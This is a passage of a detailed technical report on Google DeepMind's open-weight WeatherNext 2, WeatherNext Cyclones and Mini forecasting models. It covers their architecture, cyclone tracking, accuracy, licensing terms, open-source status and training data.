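| GenCast 1p0deg <2019 | 1° | 2018 | 1 | – |
| GenCast 1p0deg Mini <2019 | 1° | 2018 | 1 | – |
| GraphCast_operational | 0.25° | 2021 | 1 | – |
| GraphCast | 0.25° | 2017 | 1 | – |
| GraphCast_small | 1° | 2015 | 1 | – |

The names and sizes of the new files come from kashif, the outside developer who converted the models for Hugging Face, in *WeatherNext 2 Mini* and on companion pages for the full-size models. Google DeepMind's instructions for the older models include grids and training periods but no parameter counts. Google recommends WeatherNext 2 for research and for anyone running a model on their own machines, and keeps the older two for comparison with their original papers.

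In its announcement, Google DeepMind calls the small model WeatherNext 2-mini, and Google's documentation lists it as a variant of WeatherNext 2. Alet and colleagues call the same model WeatherNext Cyclones Mini in their paper's supplement, and the file names match the supplement. Mini has the same 16 cyclone outputs as the full-size WeatherNext Cyclones. It comes in two versions, one trained on data through 2022 and the other through 2023. The release has no Mini trained through 2024, and no small model that predicts wind at 100 metres as WeatherNext 2 does.

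### WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones

The two full-size models have the same architecture but were trained separately. WeatherNext Cyclones ran live during the 2025 hurricane season and produced the results in *Nature*. WeatherNext 2 is a later update that Google put into operation that October. It also takes in and predicts wind at 100 metres.

It is less clear whether the downloadable WeatherNext 2 predicts cyclones. On the page for the converted WeatherNext 2, kashif lists cyclone outputs among the model's predictions. But Google now asks WeatherNext 2 users to cite the 2025 paper, in which the network learned from weather data alone. The acknowledgements on kashif's page also omit the IBTrACS storm archive, which the acknowledgements for WeatherNext Cyclones and Mini include.

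A test run might have settled the question, but kashif could not do one because WeatherNext 2 needs 100-metre winds as input and the published sample data do not include them. WeatherNext Cyclones is the better choice for a storm's strength or wind extent, because the authors have tested its cyclone outputs.

### Why there are three yearly versions

WeatherNext Cyclones was tested on storms it had not learned from. It was trained on data through 2022 for the 2023 season, then again with one more year of data for 2024. The *Peer Review File* explains that this imitates real use, in which a weather centre could retrain the model after each season. The training recipe stayed the same from year to year.

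The release includes both of these versions and the one that ran live in 2025. The `<2025` networks were trained on the recorded track and strength of Hurricane Milton, which struck Florida in October 2024, so a good forecast of Milton would be weak evidence of their skill. Anyone studying that storm should use the `<2024` networks instead.

The default download on Hugging Face is the newest version, so it is easy to test a model by mistake on dates in its training data. To check the conversion, kashif ran a single six-hour step from 7 October 2024 with each model. The default full-size model was trained through 2024, so its training data included that date. The default Mini's training data stops at 2023. The average error in air temperature was 0.796 K for the full-size model and 0.785 K for Mini, compared with about 2.6 K for a forecast of no change. These results show that both conversions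 work, but not that Mini is better, since the two models ran on different grids and kashif tried only one date.

The older versions are useful for later storms too. A researcher could run both the `<2023` and `<2024` networks on the storms of 2024 to see how much an extra year of training data helps. The paper's 2025 test covered only the North Atlantic and East Pacific, because the 2025 storm records were still provisional during the review. Once those records are final, anyone can use the `<2025` networks to extend the test to the other oceans.

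WeatherNext 2 has only the `<2025` version, so fair tests of it can start no earlier than January 2025.

### The network

Both sizes of network use the same three stages. An encoder moves information from the latitude–longitude grid to a coarser mesh of triangles. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then calculates how the weather changes across the mesh. Finally, a decoder moves the result back to the grid.

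| | Full-size models | Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 1,038,240 | 65,160 |
| Mesh points | 40,962 | 10,242 |
| Transformer layers | 24 | 16 |
| Width (numbers held at each mesh point) | 768 | 512 |
| Attention heads | 6 | 4 |
| Reach of each layer | 32 mesh steps | 16 mesh steps |

The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. After n rounds of splitting every triangle into four, it has 10 × 4ⁿ + 2 points. The full-size models use six rounds and Mini uses five. The mesh spreads its points almost evenly over the globe, whereas a latitude–longitude grid crowds them near the poles.

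In each transformer layer, every mesh point updates its 768 numbers using those of the points around it. The network calculates how much weight to give each of those points, a process called attention, and each attention head produces its own weightings. Neighbouring mesh points are a little over 100 km apart in the full-size models and about twice that in Mini. In all of them, a single layer lets a point draw on others at least about 3,500 km away.

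The models convert data back to the grid by passing each grid point information from the three corners of the triangle that contains it. This takes about 3.1 million connections in the full-size models.

Nearly all the learned parameters are in the transformer. A standard layer has about 12 × width² parameters, so 24 layers of width 768 have roughly 170 million and 16 layers of width 512 have roughly 50 million. In one sentence, kashif gives Mini 24 layers, but the supplement and kashif's own settings for the model both give 16.

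The network has no learned parameters specific to particular places on Earth. It gets information about position from the mesh and from the maps of land and terrain. In kashif's conversion, the program builds the mesh the first time it loads the model and saves it to disk for later runs. Training for the full-size network started on a 1° grid and then moved to 0.25°. Mini's training skipped the stage that introduces the finer grid, and the rest was done at 1°.

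### From maps to storm tracks

WeatherNext Cyclones produces 16 cyclone maps at every step. One map shows where a cyclone is likely to exist, and three more give its top wind speed, its central pressure and the distance from its centre to the strongest winds. The other 12 show how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend to the north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west.

The existence map was trained to match a smooth bump that peaks at 1 at the storm's centre and fades with distance. The other maps give the values a cyclone would have if it were centred at each point. They were trained only near real storms, so their values over calm ocean mean little.

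The tracker turns the maps into a list of positions and measurements:

1. It starts from the storm's observed position. It can also start a new track if a cyclone forms during the forecast.
2. After each six-hour step, it looks for the storm's bump on the existence map, close to the previous position. It discards candidates with a value below 0.3.
3. It places the storm's centre, which can fall between grid points.
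4. It reads the other maps at that exact position. If the centre is halfway between two grid points with winds of 90 and 100 knots, the tracker records 95.
5. It repeats this for every step and every ensemble member, so each member has its own track.

The 0.3 threshold was chosen by judgement, and no tests of other values were reported. The September 2025 upgrade to the tracker also added a pruning step, because the earlier version sometimes jumped between places.

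The network never receives its own cyclone maps as input. At each step, it calculates a storm's strength from the two latest weather maps. Referee 1 asked whether this could make a storm's strength jump around from one step to the next. The authors replied that they had not seen the many false alarms such jumps would cause for rapid intensification (a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours). Forecasters using the live model had not reported jumps either, though the authors could not rule out small ones.

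The network was designed this way because live storm observations have different errors from the archive records used in training, so a network that relied on a storm's last known strength might do worse in live use. But a forecaster who knows a storm's current strength from an aircraft measurement cannot give it to the network. The tracker uses the observed position to locate the storm, but the network has to estimate the storm's strength from ECMWF's analyses.

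### The code and the promises

Most of the authors' promises have a clear match in the release.

| Promised item | Status | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Full inference code, including the architecture | Released | kashif was able to rebuild the network for another software library |
| Weights of WeatherNext Cyclones | Released | 12 networks, four for each of three cut-offs |
| Smaller 1° model | Released | Two networks |
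| Storm tracker | Released | In Google DeepMind's repository, but not in the Hugging Face conversions |
| Normalisation statistics | Released | The Hugging Face conversions include them too |
| Demonstration notebooks | Released | Mini runs in a free Colab notebook |
| Sample data | Released, with a gap | No 100-metre winds, so the samples cannot run WeatherNext 2 |
| Code for turning storm records into maps | Not on Google's list | Needed for training on new storm records |
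| Minimal training pipeline | Not on Google's list | Needed for retraining without writing new code |

The conversions are good evidence that the architecture and weights are complete, which was Referee 3's main concern. A network rebuilt from an incomplete description would not fit the published weights. For WeatherNext 2, kashif matched all 488 blocks of weights to the rebuilt network, with none missing or left over. For WeatherNext Cyclones, the rebuilt network also produced a sensible forecast.

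Both items missing from Google's list are for training. The list is short, and its "model code" entry could include some of this material, so an agency that plans to retrain the model should check the repository before committing money or staff.

Google DeepMind's older package included training code for GraphCast and GenCast. Its notebooks calculate a forecast's error and how each weight should change to reduce it, which is the core of a training program. A complete program also has to load decades of data, spread the work over many chips and follow the right training schedule.

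Alet and colleagues give that schedule in the supplement. The six stages have 400,000, 100,000, 32,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 18,000 weight updates. The fourth stage trains only the part of the network that produces the cyclone maps, and the last trains the network on its own multi-step forecasts. Because cyclones cover so little of the globe, the training gives extra weight to errors in predicting their existence, wind speed and pressure. A skilled team could write a training program from this description, but adapting a working one would be much faster.

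Several other things that users might want are missing from Google's list and from kashif's conversions:

- **Evaluation code.** The authors never promised it, so anyone checking the published errors has to rebuild the scoring from the paper's description.
- **Code for correcting forecasts with the latest observations.** Many of the published storm results depend on this correction.
- **Hourly forecasts.** Google's cloud service offers them for some variables, but the released models move in six-hour steps.
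- **A version made for ERA5.** GenCast came in versions for ERA5 and for live analyses. The new models are all meant to start from ECMWF's operational analyses.
- **The weather-only network.** The authors compared WeatherNext Cyclones with a version trained without storm records. Outsiders would need that version to repeat the comparison.

### How accurate the full-size model is

Alet and colleagues tested WeatherNext Cyclones on storms from 2023 and 2024, using a version trained on data through the previous year for each. They counted a forecast only when the storm was tropical or subtropical and every model in the comparison had predicted it. For each ensemble, they averaged the members that still had the storm, as long as these made up at least 30% of the ensemble.

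They measured a model's advantage in hours of lead time. Errors grow the further ahead a model forecasts, so they set a fixed error level and compared how far ahead each model could forecast before its average error reached that level.

In forecasts of storms worldwide, WeatherNext Cyclones' track error took 27 hours longer to reach 300 km than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. At the same lead time, its track error was about 100 km smaller. In the North Atlantic and East Pacific, its intensity error took 40 hours longer to reach 15 knots than that of HWRF, a physics-based hurricane model, and was 4 knots smaller at the same lead time.

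By the same measures, ECMWF's ensemble had gained about 22 hours on track over a decade, and HWRF about 31 hours on intensity. Google DeepMind bases its statement that the model is worth roughly a decade of progress on this comparison. The comparison gives a reasonable idea of the size of the improvement, but WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on ECMWF's analyses and starts its forecasts from them, so it depends on much of the physics-based progress it is measured against.

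HWRF is also an old baseline. It was chosen for its long record, but newer models have replaced it. HAFS, the US government's current hurricane model, is more relevant to a forecaster choosing between models today.

In a comparison with HAFS and three other regional models, WeatherNext Cyclones also had the lowest average track error at every lead time up to five days and the lowest average intensity error at almost every one. The comparison included 718 forecasts at one day and 216 at five days.

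HAFS had the lower intensity error fairly often, which the averages hide, whereas WeatherNext Cyclones rarely did much worse on track. Mapping the results by storm position showed no clear pattern by ocean or distance from land. A further check, made in reply to Referee 5, found no significant link between a storm's strength and the advantage over HAFS. Forecasters therefore have no simple rule for when to prefer HAFS, which is a good reason to keep looking at both.

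The comparison also gives WeatherNext Cyclones one advantage, because its figures are averages over an ensemble while HAFS makes a single forecast. Averaging cancels some of the random error. The paper acknowledges this but notes that forecasters do use ensemble averages. Someone who runs a single member of the model should expect larger errors than the published ones.

The latest model run is not ready when forecasters need it, so they take the run from six hours earlier and correct it with the storm's latest observed position and strength. Many of the paper's results use forecasts corrected in this way, though the 27-hour and 40-hour gains do not. In the corrected comparisons, the paper treats ECMWF's ensemble as if it also arrived within six hours. Forecasters usually get it after 12 hours, so the real advantage over it is probably larger.

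A chart in Google DeepMind's announcement shows that three-day forecasts from 2023 to 2025 had average errors of around 100 km in position and 11 knots in intensity.

There is less evidence of the model's accuracy at long range. It forecasts 15 days ahead, but few cyclones last longer than a week, so the direct comparisons of track and intensity stop at seven days. The tests of storm probabilities stop at ten. There was no separate test of how well the model predicts when and where a cyclone will form, partly because records of cyclone formation are unreliable.

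Large ensembles are most useful to people who would act on a small risk. If protecting a site costs a thousandth of the damage a storm would do, even a slight chance of a hit justifies the expense. In the paper's evaluation, a 1,000-member forecast seven days ahead was more valuable to such a user than a 50-member forecast five days ahead.

### General weather, and storms without the cyclone maps

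WeatherNext Cyclones also works as a general weather model. For 2023 weather, its probability forecasts scored better than those of ECMWF's ensemble in 99.2% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 10.8% on average. It gained an average of about 26 hours of lead time over ECMWF's ensemble and 19 hours over GenCast.

Those figures should be a fair guide to WeatherNext 2, because training on cyclones made almost no difference to general weather forecasts in the paper's tests. They do not directly measure the released WeatherNext 2 networks, which came from a separate training run.

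Users could still track storms with WeatherNext 2 by running its output through TempestExtremes, a public program that finds cyclones in ordinary weather maps. The researchers tested this method on 2023 storms with their weather-only network and with WeatherNext Cyclones. Training on storm records improved the tracks only slightly, at lead times of about five to seven days, and barely changed the intensity forecasts.

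The large improvement in intensity forecasts came from reading the cyclone maps. A 0.25° grid is too coarse to show a storm's peak winds, so a program that estimates strength from the gridded winds will usually underestimate it. WeatherNext 2 with an ordinary tracker should therefore predict a storm's track nearly as well as WeatherNext Cyclones, but its strength less accurately.

### How accurate Mini is

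Mini does worse than the full-size model on track, intensity and wind extent, but it outperforms most of the earlier models in most comparisons. The comparisons were with GenCast, ECMWF's ensemble and HAFS, and used 654 track forecasts at one day and 188 at five days.

Mini's probabilities are less reliable at short range, where its ensemble members are more spread out than their errors justify. This also makes its probabilities of rapid intensification less reliable. The paper attributes the excess spread to the coarse starting data, which leave more uncertainty in the corrected short-range forecasts. Mini also has only one network for each cut-off, so its ensemble cannot reflect differences between separately trained networks.

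Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement that Mini "shows great performance", but the supplement describes it as mainly a lightweight demonstration that does not reflect the skill of the full-size model. The supplement is the better guide for users. Mini is suitable for learning the software, testing a tracker or trying out a research idea, but a weather agency should judge WeatherNext Cyclones by the full-size version.

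Mini may be more valuable for research than for forecasting. Its grid points are about 111 km apart, too far to show the core of a hurricane, yet it often predicts wind speeds better than models with much finer grids. Google DeepMind says that nobody fully understands how its models do this. Mini needs little enough computing power for outside researchers to run it many times with different starting weather, to see which features affect a storm's predicted strength.

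## The licences and what they allow

Google released the code and the weights under different licences. In a notice on its developer site, Google puts the notebooks and their code under the Apache License 2.0 and "all other materials" under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 International licence (CC BY 4.0). Both licences let anyone use, change and share the material free of charge, including for commercial purposes.

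The notice does not mention the weights, but Google's separate terms of use cover the weights and code of all its open models. Those terms license code under Apache 2.0 and "non-code assets" under CC BY 4.0. On the Hugging Face pages, kashif also lists CC BY 4.0 as the licence for the weights.

At least one press report, Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources WeatherNext AI Cyclone Forecasting Model* (2026), wrongly puts both the code and the weights under Apache 2.0. The mistake is easy to make because software sites often label a whole repository with a single licence. The Ecosyste.ms record for GraphCast, for example, lists the repository's licence as Apache 2.0, although the instructions in the same record put the weights under a non-commercial licence. *Google DeepMind open sources WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones* (van Weelie, 2026), published by the consultancy DataNorth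 a day after the release, correctly reports separate licences for the code and the weights.

### What each licence requires

| | Apache 2.0 (code and notebooks) | CC BY 4.0 (weights and other materials) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed |
| Modification | Allowed | Allowed |
| Redistribution | Allowed, with a copy of the licence | Allowed, with the licence text or a link to it |
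| Credit | Keep the existing copyright and attribution notices | Name the creator and keep the notices supplied with the material |
| Notice of changes | Put a prominent notice in each changed file | State that the material has changed |
| Terms for a changed version | The distributor's choice, if the conditions above are met | The distributor's choice, if recipients can still comply with CC BY 4.0 |
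| Patents | Each contributor licenses the patents its code would infringe | No patent licence |
| Trademarks | No licence, beyond describing where the code came from | No licence |
| Warranty | None | None |

Users must give credit and describe their changes only when they pass the material on. A company that changes the weights and runs them only on its own machines does not have to publish anything. Someone who breaks the conditions of CC BY 4.0 loses the licence automatically, but regains it by fixing the problem within 30 days of discovering it.

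Mistaking one licence for the other matters in practice mainly because they treat patents differently. Copyright covers a particular file or program, while a patent can cover a method, however someone writes the program. Under Apache 2.0, anyone who runs Google's code also gets a licence to any Google patents that the code would otherwise infringe. They lose that patent licence if they sue someone over a claim that the code infringes their own patent. CC BY 4.0 expressly grants no patent rights.

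Anyone who runs the weights with Google's code has the patent licence that covers that code. A company that downloads only the weights and writes its own program for the network has less protection. The conversion by kashif is somewhere in between, because it rebuilds Google's network for another software library. The difference matters only if Google holds a relevant patent and chooses to enforce it, but a company about to build a product on a rewritten network should check.

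The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects trained weights, because a computer, not a person, produces them. CC BY 4.0 applies only where a user would otherwise need permission, so its conditions might not bind anyone in a country that doesn't protect weights. Few users would gain much by challenging the conditions, because they are so light.

### An insurer, a weather agency and a software company

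An insurer could run WeatherNext Cyclones on its own servers and sell the forecasts to its clients without paying Google or asking for approval. The conditions on redistribution probably would not apply, because the insurer would share the forecasts but not the code or weights. A court could conceivably treat a forecast as an adaptation of the weights, but a line crediting Google DeepMind would deal with most of that risk.

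The insurer has more freedom with forecasts it makes itself than with the ones Google supplies. Under Google's terms for live data, it could not resell the maps themselves. Those terms probably do not apply to forecasts that users make. Their wording, "any forecasts, predictions, or data" about the future, could seem to include such forecasts, but it appears in a passage on data licensing, and Google covers the downloadable models separately, under the two open licences.

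The open licences also have no list of excluded countries, so an insurer in Japan can use the models even though it cannot accept the live-data terms. It would still have to follow Japanese law, which requires businesses to get a permit before they issue weather forecasts.

If a forecast is badly wrong, the insurer bears the loss. Google supplies everything "as is" and accepts no liability as far as the law allows, whereas for the live data it accepts liability of up to $500. The insurer would itself have to test the model and decide what to promise its clients.

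A weather agency can fine-tune the model on local storm records and use the result for its official forecasts. It would need authorisation to do this on Google's cloud service. It can keep the new weights to itself, give them to a neighbouring country or license them to a private forecaster. If it had started from GraphCast under the original terms, it could have shared its version only under the same non-commercial licence.

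The most valuable term for an agency may be that neither licence can be revoked while the user keeps to its conditions. Google can stop offering the files, but it cannot withdraw permission from an agency that already has them. By contrast, Google can end a user's rights to the live data and require the user to delete everything. The open licences do not oblige Google to fix bugs or train new versions, and van Weelie notes that the models are not an officially supported Google product, so an agency that relies on them needs its own staff to maintain them.

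The third user is a software company that has improved the weights for wind-farm operators and wants to sell copies. It has to:

1. Credit Google DeepMind and keep the copyright, licence and warranty notices that came with the weights.
2. State that it has changed the weights.
3. Include the text of CC BY 4.0 or a link to it.
4. If it also supplies Google's code, include the Apache licence and put a notice in each file it has changed.

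A company that adapts the weights can charge for its version and forbid customers to copy its improvements. But it cannot use its contract to take away the rights people have to Google's original weights under CC BY 4.0. It also cannot suggest that Google endorses the product, and neither licence lets it use the WeatherNext name as its own brand.

The Hugging Face page for the converted Mini model is an example of this that a company could follow. On it, kashif names Google DeepMind as the source, gives both licences, links to the original repository and lists the original checkpoint for each converted file. The page also reproduces the acknowledgements for the ECMWF and storm data used in training.

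### The older GraphCast and GenCast weights

Google has also quietly relicensed the weights of its two older models. Ecosyste.ms still listed the non-commercial licence in June 2026. Google now lists both models in the same repository as WeatherNext 2, under a notice that licenses everything except code under CC BY 4.0. Google names them in its terms of use as WeatherNext Gen and WeatherNext Graph.

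Google DeepMind did not mention the change in its August announcement, though it could matter to companies that had ruled out GraphCast because of its licence. The instructions for the older models list DeepMind as the copyright holder, and a copyright holder can offer the same files under a second, looser licence at any time.

The licence change does not automatically apply to models that other people built on the old weights. The versions of GraphCast that csubich retrained carry the non-commercial, share-alike licence, and csubich has rights in the modifications. A business that wants to use them commercially should ask csubich to change the licence, or wait until that happens. Old copies of Google's own weights may still have the non-commercial notice attached. The simplest option for a commercial user is to download the weights again from Google and keep a dated copy of the new terms.

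### Research use, official warnings and the agencies

In its terms of use, Google calls WeatherNext an experimental system under active research and supplies its output "for informational and research purposes". It tells users never to rely on WeatherNext alone to protect life and property, and to defer to official alerts.

Neither licence limits use to research, though a commercial user might read the disclaimer's reference to research that way. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) lists "operational forecasting" among the things people are free to do with the release. The disclaimer is better read as a warning about reliability. It also tells users to defer to official sources, which is awkward for a national weather agency because the agency is the official source. An agency can use the model to prepare its warnings, but it has to take responsibility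 for them.

A second disclaimer is harder to reconcile with the facts. On the page for Mini, kashif writes that the model was not produced in collaboration with, or endorsed by, any government meteorological agency. But Google describes the cyclone version of WeatherNext 2 as "developed in collaboration with" the US National Hurricane Center, CIRA and the UK Met Office. In its announcement, Google DeepMind thanks all three for their partnership and their contributions to the paper, whose co-authors include Hurricane Center and Met Office staff.

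The wording probably comes from the disclaimer for GraphCast and GenCast. In the older instructions, which Ecosyste.ms also reproduces, Google DeepMind said the models were not based on data published by any government weather agency, produced in collaboration with one or endorsed by one. The version on kashif's page leaves out the statement about data, which could not be true of a model trained on IBTrACS, an archive run by the US government's NOAA. The statement about collaboration does not fit WeatherNext Cyclones either.

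The third can still be true, because scientists can help develop a model and write a paper about it without their agency approving the model for anyone else's use. The Hurricane Center used the live forecasts as one source of guidance among several, which also does not amount to endorsing the files that anyone can now download. A company selling forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones can fairly mention the agencies' part in the research, but should not imply that the agencies endorse its product.

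### "Open source" or "open weights"

Google DeepMind announced that it was "open sourcing" the models, and Google advertises them as available under "permissive open source licenses". In September 2026, Google's page *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather* described them as "open source research models".

The "open source" label is uncontroversial for the code, because the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has approved Apache 2.0. But a program that runs a network is only part of an AI system, and in October 2024 the OSI published a separate Open Source AI Definition. Version 1.0 sets out four freedoms and three things a developer must supply so that people can exercise those freedoms.

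| Requirement | WeatherNext release | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to use the system for any purpose, without asking | Neither licence restricts who can use it or why | Yes |
| Freedom to study how it works | Architecture, weights and a detailed paper are public | Mostly |
| Freedom to modify it | The licences allow it, but Google lists no training pipeline | In law, yes; in practice, partly |
| Freedom to share it, changed or unchanged | Both licences allow it | Yes |
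| Information about the training data | The paper identifies the main datasets and describes how the authors prepared them | Largely |
| Complete code for training and running the system | Inference code is public; the training pipeline and the code for preparing storm records are not on Google's list | No, going by the list |
| Parameters, under terms the OSI approves | All the main weights are public, under CC BY 4.0 | Debatable |

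The definition requires a developer to provide enough information for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, including where to get any data that others can obtain. The developer does not have to release the training data itself. WeatherNext's training data is better documented than that of most large language models, whose developers rarely say exactly what they trained on.

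It is less clear whether the weights count as open source. Their licence, CC BY 4.0, allows everything the four freedoms cover, but it is not on the OSI's list of approved licences, which are for software. It also grants no patent licence, which could be an obstacle. In 2012, OSI reviewers could not agree whether to approve CC0, Creative Commons' tool for giving up copyright, largely because it too withholds patent rights.

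The training code is the main problem. The OSI asks for the complete code, including the programs that process the data and the settings used in training, and it also mentions code for validation and testing. Google DeepMind promised *Nature* only a "minimal" training pipeline and did not promise the evaluation code. So even if the repository contains the pipeline, the release would probably fall short of the OSI's definition. The same requirements apply if Google calls only the model or the weights open source.

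"Open weights" is therefore the safer name. It implies that a weather agency can download and run the trained networks, but not that it can repeat the training. However, people also use the term for models whose licences forbid certain uses or exclude large companies, and WeatherNext has no such restrictions. "Open weights with open-source inference code" is an accurate description, though a clumsy one.

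The relicensed GraphCast and GenCast may now come closer to the OSI's definition than the new models do. Their package included example training code, and Google has now lifted the ban on commercial use that clearly ruled them out before.

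## The data needed for training and for a live forecast

Google's licences cover the code and the weights, but the models also need weather data, most of which comes from other organisations. The data a user has to obtain depends on the task.

| Task | Data needed | Comes with the release? | Source for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying out the software | Snapshots of past weather | Yes, except the 100-metre winds for WeatherNext 2 | ECMWF |
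| Training a network | ERA5, HRES-fc0 and IBTrACS | No | ECMWF, WeatherBench 2 and NOAA |
| Making a live forecast | The two latest HRES-fc0 snapshots | No | ECMWF |
| Tracking a live storm | Its current position, from TCVitals | No | US forecast centres |

Google keeps the sample data in the same storage bucket as the weights and refers anyone who needs training data to the repository's instructions. An open licence for the weights does not grant rights to the data. In the instructions for GraphCast and GenCast, Google DeepMind warned that outside datasets may have their own terms and left users to check them.

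### ERA5, HRES-fc0 and the six training stages

ECMWF made ERA5 by running one version of its forecasting system, which it had used live for most of 2016, over decades of old observations. HRES-fc0 comes from the live system, so its characteristics can change whenever ECMWF upgrades that system.

Alet and colleagues used ERA5 snapshots at six-hour intervals from 1 January 1979 to 15 January 2018. They used HRES-fc0 from 2016 to the end of 2022, 2023 or 2024, depending on the version of the network.

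Google DeepMind's announcement says the atmospheric training data is nearly 20 terabytes. ERA5 alone is that large, since its training period contains 57,040 snapshots with 84 values at each of 1,038,240 grid points, or 19.9 terabytes at four bytes per value. The same calculation gives about 4.5 terabytes more for HRES-fc0 from 2016–2024.

| Stage | Data | Grid | Time step | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
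| 1 | ERA5 | 1° | 12 hours | The network learns general weather |
| 2 | ERA5 | 1° | 6 hours | The time step shortens |
| 3 | ERA5 | 0.25° | 6 hours | The grid becomes finer |
| 4 | ERA5 and storm records | 0.25° | 6 hours | Only the cyclone outputs learn |
| 5 | ERA5 and storm records | 0.25° | 6 hours | The whole network learns from both |
| 6 | HRES-fc0 and storm records | 0.25° | 6 hours | The network switches to live analyses and longer forecasts |

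The storm records probably enter training at stage 4, because stage 3 does not train the cyclone outputs, although a caption in the supplement gives stage 3.

Most of the training uses a dataset much smaller than 20 terabytes. Stages 1 and 2, which make up 500,000 of the 575,000 weight updates, use a 1° copy of ERA5 that takes up only about 1.2 terabytes. With 64 examples per update, the network goes through that copy more than 500 times. It then goes through the full-resolution ERA5 data about 64 times in stages 3 to 5. Anyone repeating the training would need the data on fast storage close to the chips, because downloading each snapshot every time would be far too slow.

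Only stage 6 uses weather data from after mid-January 2018, so a team could in principle update a network by repeating that stage with another year of HRES-fc0 and storm records.

It would also need another year of ERA5, but only for rainfall. HRES-fc0 has no usable rainfall data, so Alet and colleagues took rainfall from ERA5 in the last stage as well. They also used ERA5 rainfall in their tests, so anyone checking the published rainfall scores needs the same data.

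### Storm records on a US scale

IBTrACS supplies nearly 5,000 past storms, which is very few compared with the weather data. The *Peer Review File* explains that a separate program for reading storms from weather maps would have only those cases to learn from. Training one network on both kinds of data lets it apply what it learns from ordinary weather to cyclones.

Agencies often publish different figures for the same storm, and IBTrACS keeps them in separate columns. Alet and colleagues used the US columns for position, wind speed, pressure and wind extent. These come from the National Hurricane Center (NHC) and the Joint Typhoon Warning Center (JTWC), a US military centre that covers most of the other cyclone regions. Both centres define wind speed as a one-minute average, so the network's training data use the same definition worldwide.

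Training also uses wind speeds from agencies in China, India, Réunion and Australia. For each of the four, a straight-line formula converts the agency's figures to the US scale. The formulas were fitted to cases from 1979 to 2015 in which a storm had both a US wind speed and one from the other agency. The average of the converted values is a second wind target for training. If two agencies' figures for a storm convert to 88 and 92 knots, for example, the target is 90.

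This adds evidence but doesn't help a centre that issues warnings in ten-minute winds, because the target is still on the US scale. Japan's agency, the official centre for the north-west Pacific, is not among the four. This second wind speed was not tested, and Hugging Face's list of the model's 16 cyclone outputs includes only one wind speed.

The quality of the records also varies by region. Aircraft regularly fly into Atlantic hurricanes to measure them, while forecasters in most other regions estimate a storm's strength mainly from satellite images. Referee 3 asked whether the network might learn patterns from the well-observed North Atlantic that do not hold elsewhere, such as in the Indian Ocean.

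The authors called this a valid concern but replied that the atmospheric data is equally good everywhere, and that the model beat its rivals in every region in 2023 and 2024. Those regional results are weaker evidence than they look, because the test records come from the same US columns as the training records. If US wind estimates are consistently too low in one ocean, the network will learn to predict winds that are too low there and still score well. An agency in that region could check by comparing the forecasts with its own measurements, such as winds from island weather stations.

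The least reliable target is probably the distance from a storm's centre to its strongest winds, which matters for predicting storm surge. Referee 5 pointed out that the NHC didn't begin checking this distance after each season until 2021, and then only for the Atlantic. Most of the training data is older than that. In their reply, the authors showed that the model still predicted the distance better than HAFS and ECMWF's ensemble, but they left the result out of the paper because they had doubts about the records.

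Anyone preparing storm records for training also has to handle missing values for wind extent. In the paper's training data, zeros replaced these values wherever the storm's top wind speed allowed it, leaving about 1–2% missing.

A centre in the Indian Ocean that wants to retrain each year soon after its season may also have to use provisional records, like those that limited the paper's 2025 test.

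### The inputs for one forecast

WeatherNext Cyclones needs 83 weather fields, where a field is one variable at one level over the whole globe.

| Input | Levels | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Geopotential (in effect, the height of each pressure level) | 13 | 13 |
| Temperature | 13 | 13 |
| Specific humidity | 13 | 13 |
| Eastward wind | 13 | 13 |
| Northward wind | 13 | 13 |
| Vertical velocity | 13 | 13 |
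| Air temperature at 2 metres | Surface | 1 |
| Eastward and northward wind at 10 metres | Surface | 2 |
| Sea-level pressure | Surface | 1 |
| Sea surface temperature | Surface | 1 |
| **Total** | | **83** |

The 13 levels are 1000, 925, 850, 700, 600, 500, 400, 300, 250, 200, 150, 100 and 50 hPa. The first is near the ground and the last is about 20 km up.

The model needs all 83 fields at two times six hours apart, on a grid of 721 × 1,440 points. At four bytes per value, the input comes to:

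83 × 2 × 721 × 1,440 × 4 bytes ≈ 690 MB

Compressed files would be smaller. The terrain height and the map of land and sea never change, so a user needs to get them only once. The program calculates the time of day and the time of year.

Google's WeatherNext 2 also takes in the eastward and northward wind at 100 metres, which brings its input to 85 fields and about 706 MB. The extra 17 MB adds little to the download, but the model cannot run without those winds. Alet and colleagues found that including them made very little difference to forecasts of other variables, so a user who can't get them can run WeatherNext Cyclones instead and probably lose little, unless the forecast needs winds at that height, as it would for a wind farm.

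Mini uses the same 83 fields on a grid of 181 × 360 points, so its input is only about 43 MB.

An agency that runs the model every six hours needs only one new snapshot per run. The noon run, for example, uses the 6 a.m. and noon snapshots, and the agency already has the 6 a.m. one from the previous run. Each snapshot is about 345 MB, so four runs a day require about 1.4 GB of new data. The forecasts take up far more space than the inputs.

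Someone who prepares their own files could easily miss how sea surface temperature is handled over land, where ERA5 leaves a blank and HRES-fc0 has a placeholder number. In training, Alet and colleagues replaced both with the lowest sea surface temperature in a sample of ERA5. A live input file needs the same replacement, or the network will get values over land that it never had in training.

### Why the forecast should start from HRES-fc0

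Google lists HRES-fc0 as the starting data for WeatherNext 2, and the Hugging Face pages recommend it for all the converted models. The last training stage adapted the networks to HRES-fc0. ERA5 also arrives too late for live use, since even its preliminary version is released about five days behind real time.

Tests on past weather that start from ERA5 may make the model look too good, because ERA5 uses later observations than a live forecast could. ECMWF builds ERA5 from 12-hour blocks of observations, one of which runs from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. UTC, so the midnight snapshot draws on observations made up to nine hours later. HRES-fc0 uses observations from no more than three hours after the snapshot, and only those that had arrived in time for the live forecast. A midnight forecast that starts from ERA5 therefore has up to six more hours of observations behind it than a real forecast could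 have had.

The choice of analysis also matters because all of WeatherNext's ensemble members start from the same one. If it puts a storm in the wrong place, all 1,000 members start with that error. Many weather centres instead vary the analysis slightly from member to member to allow for errors. After a question from Referee 1, the authors corrected their paper to make clear that the ensemble does not sample uncertainty in the starting state.

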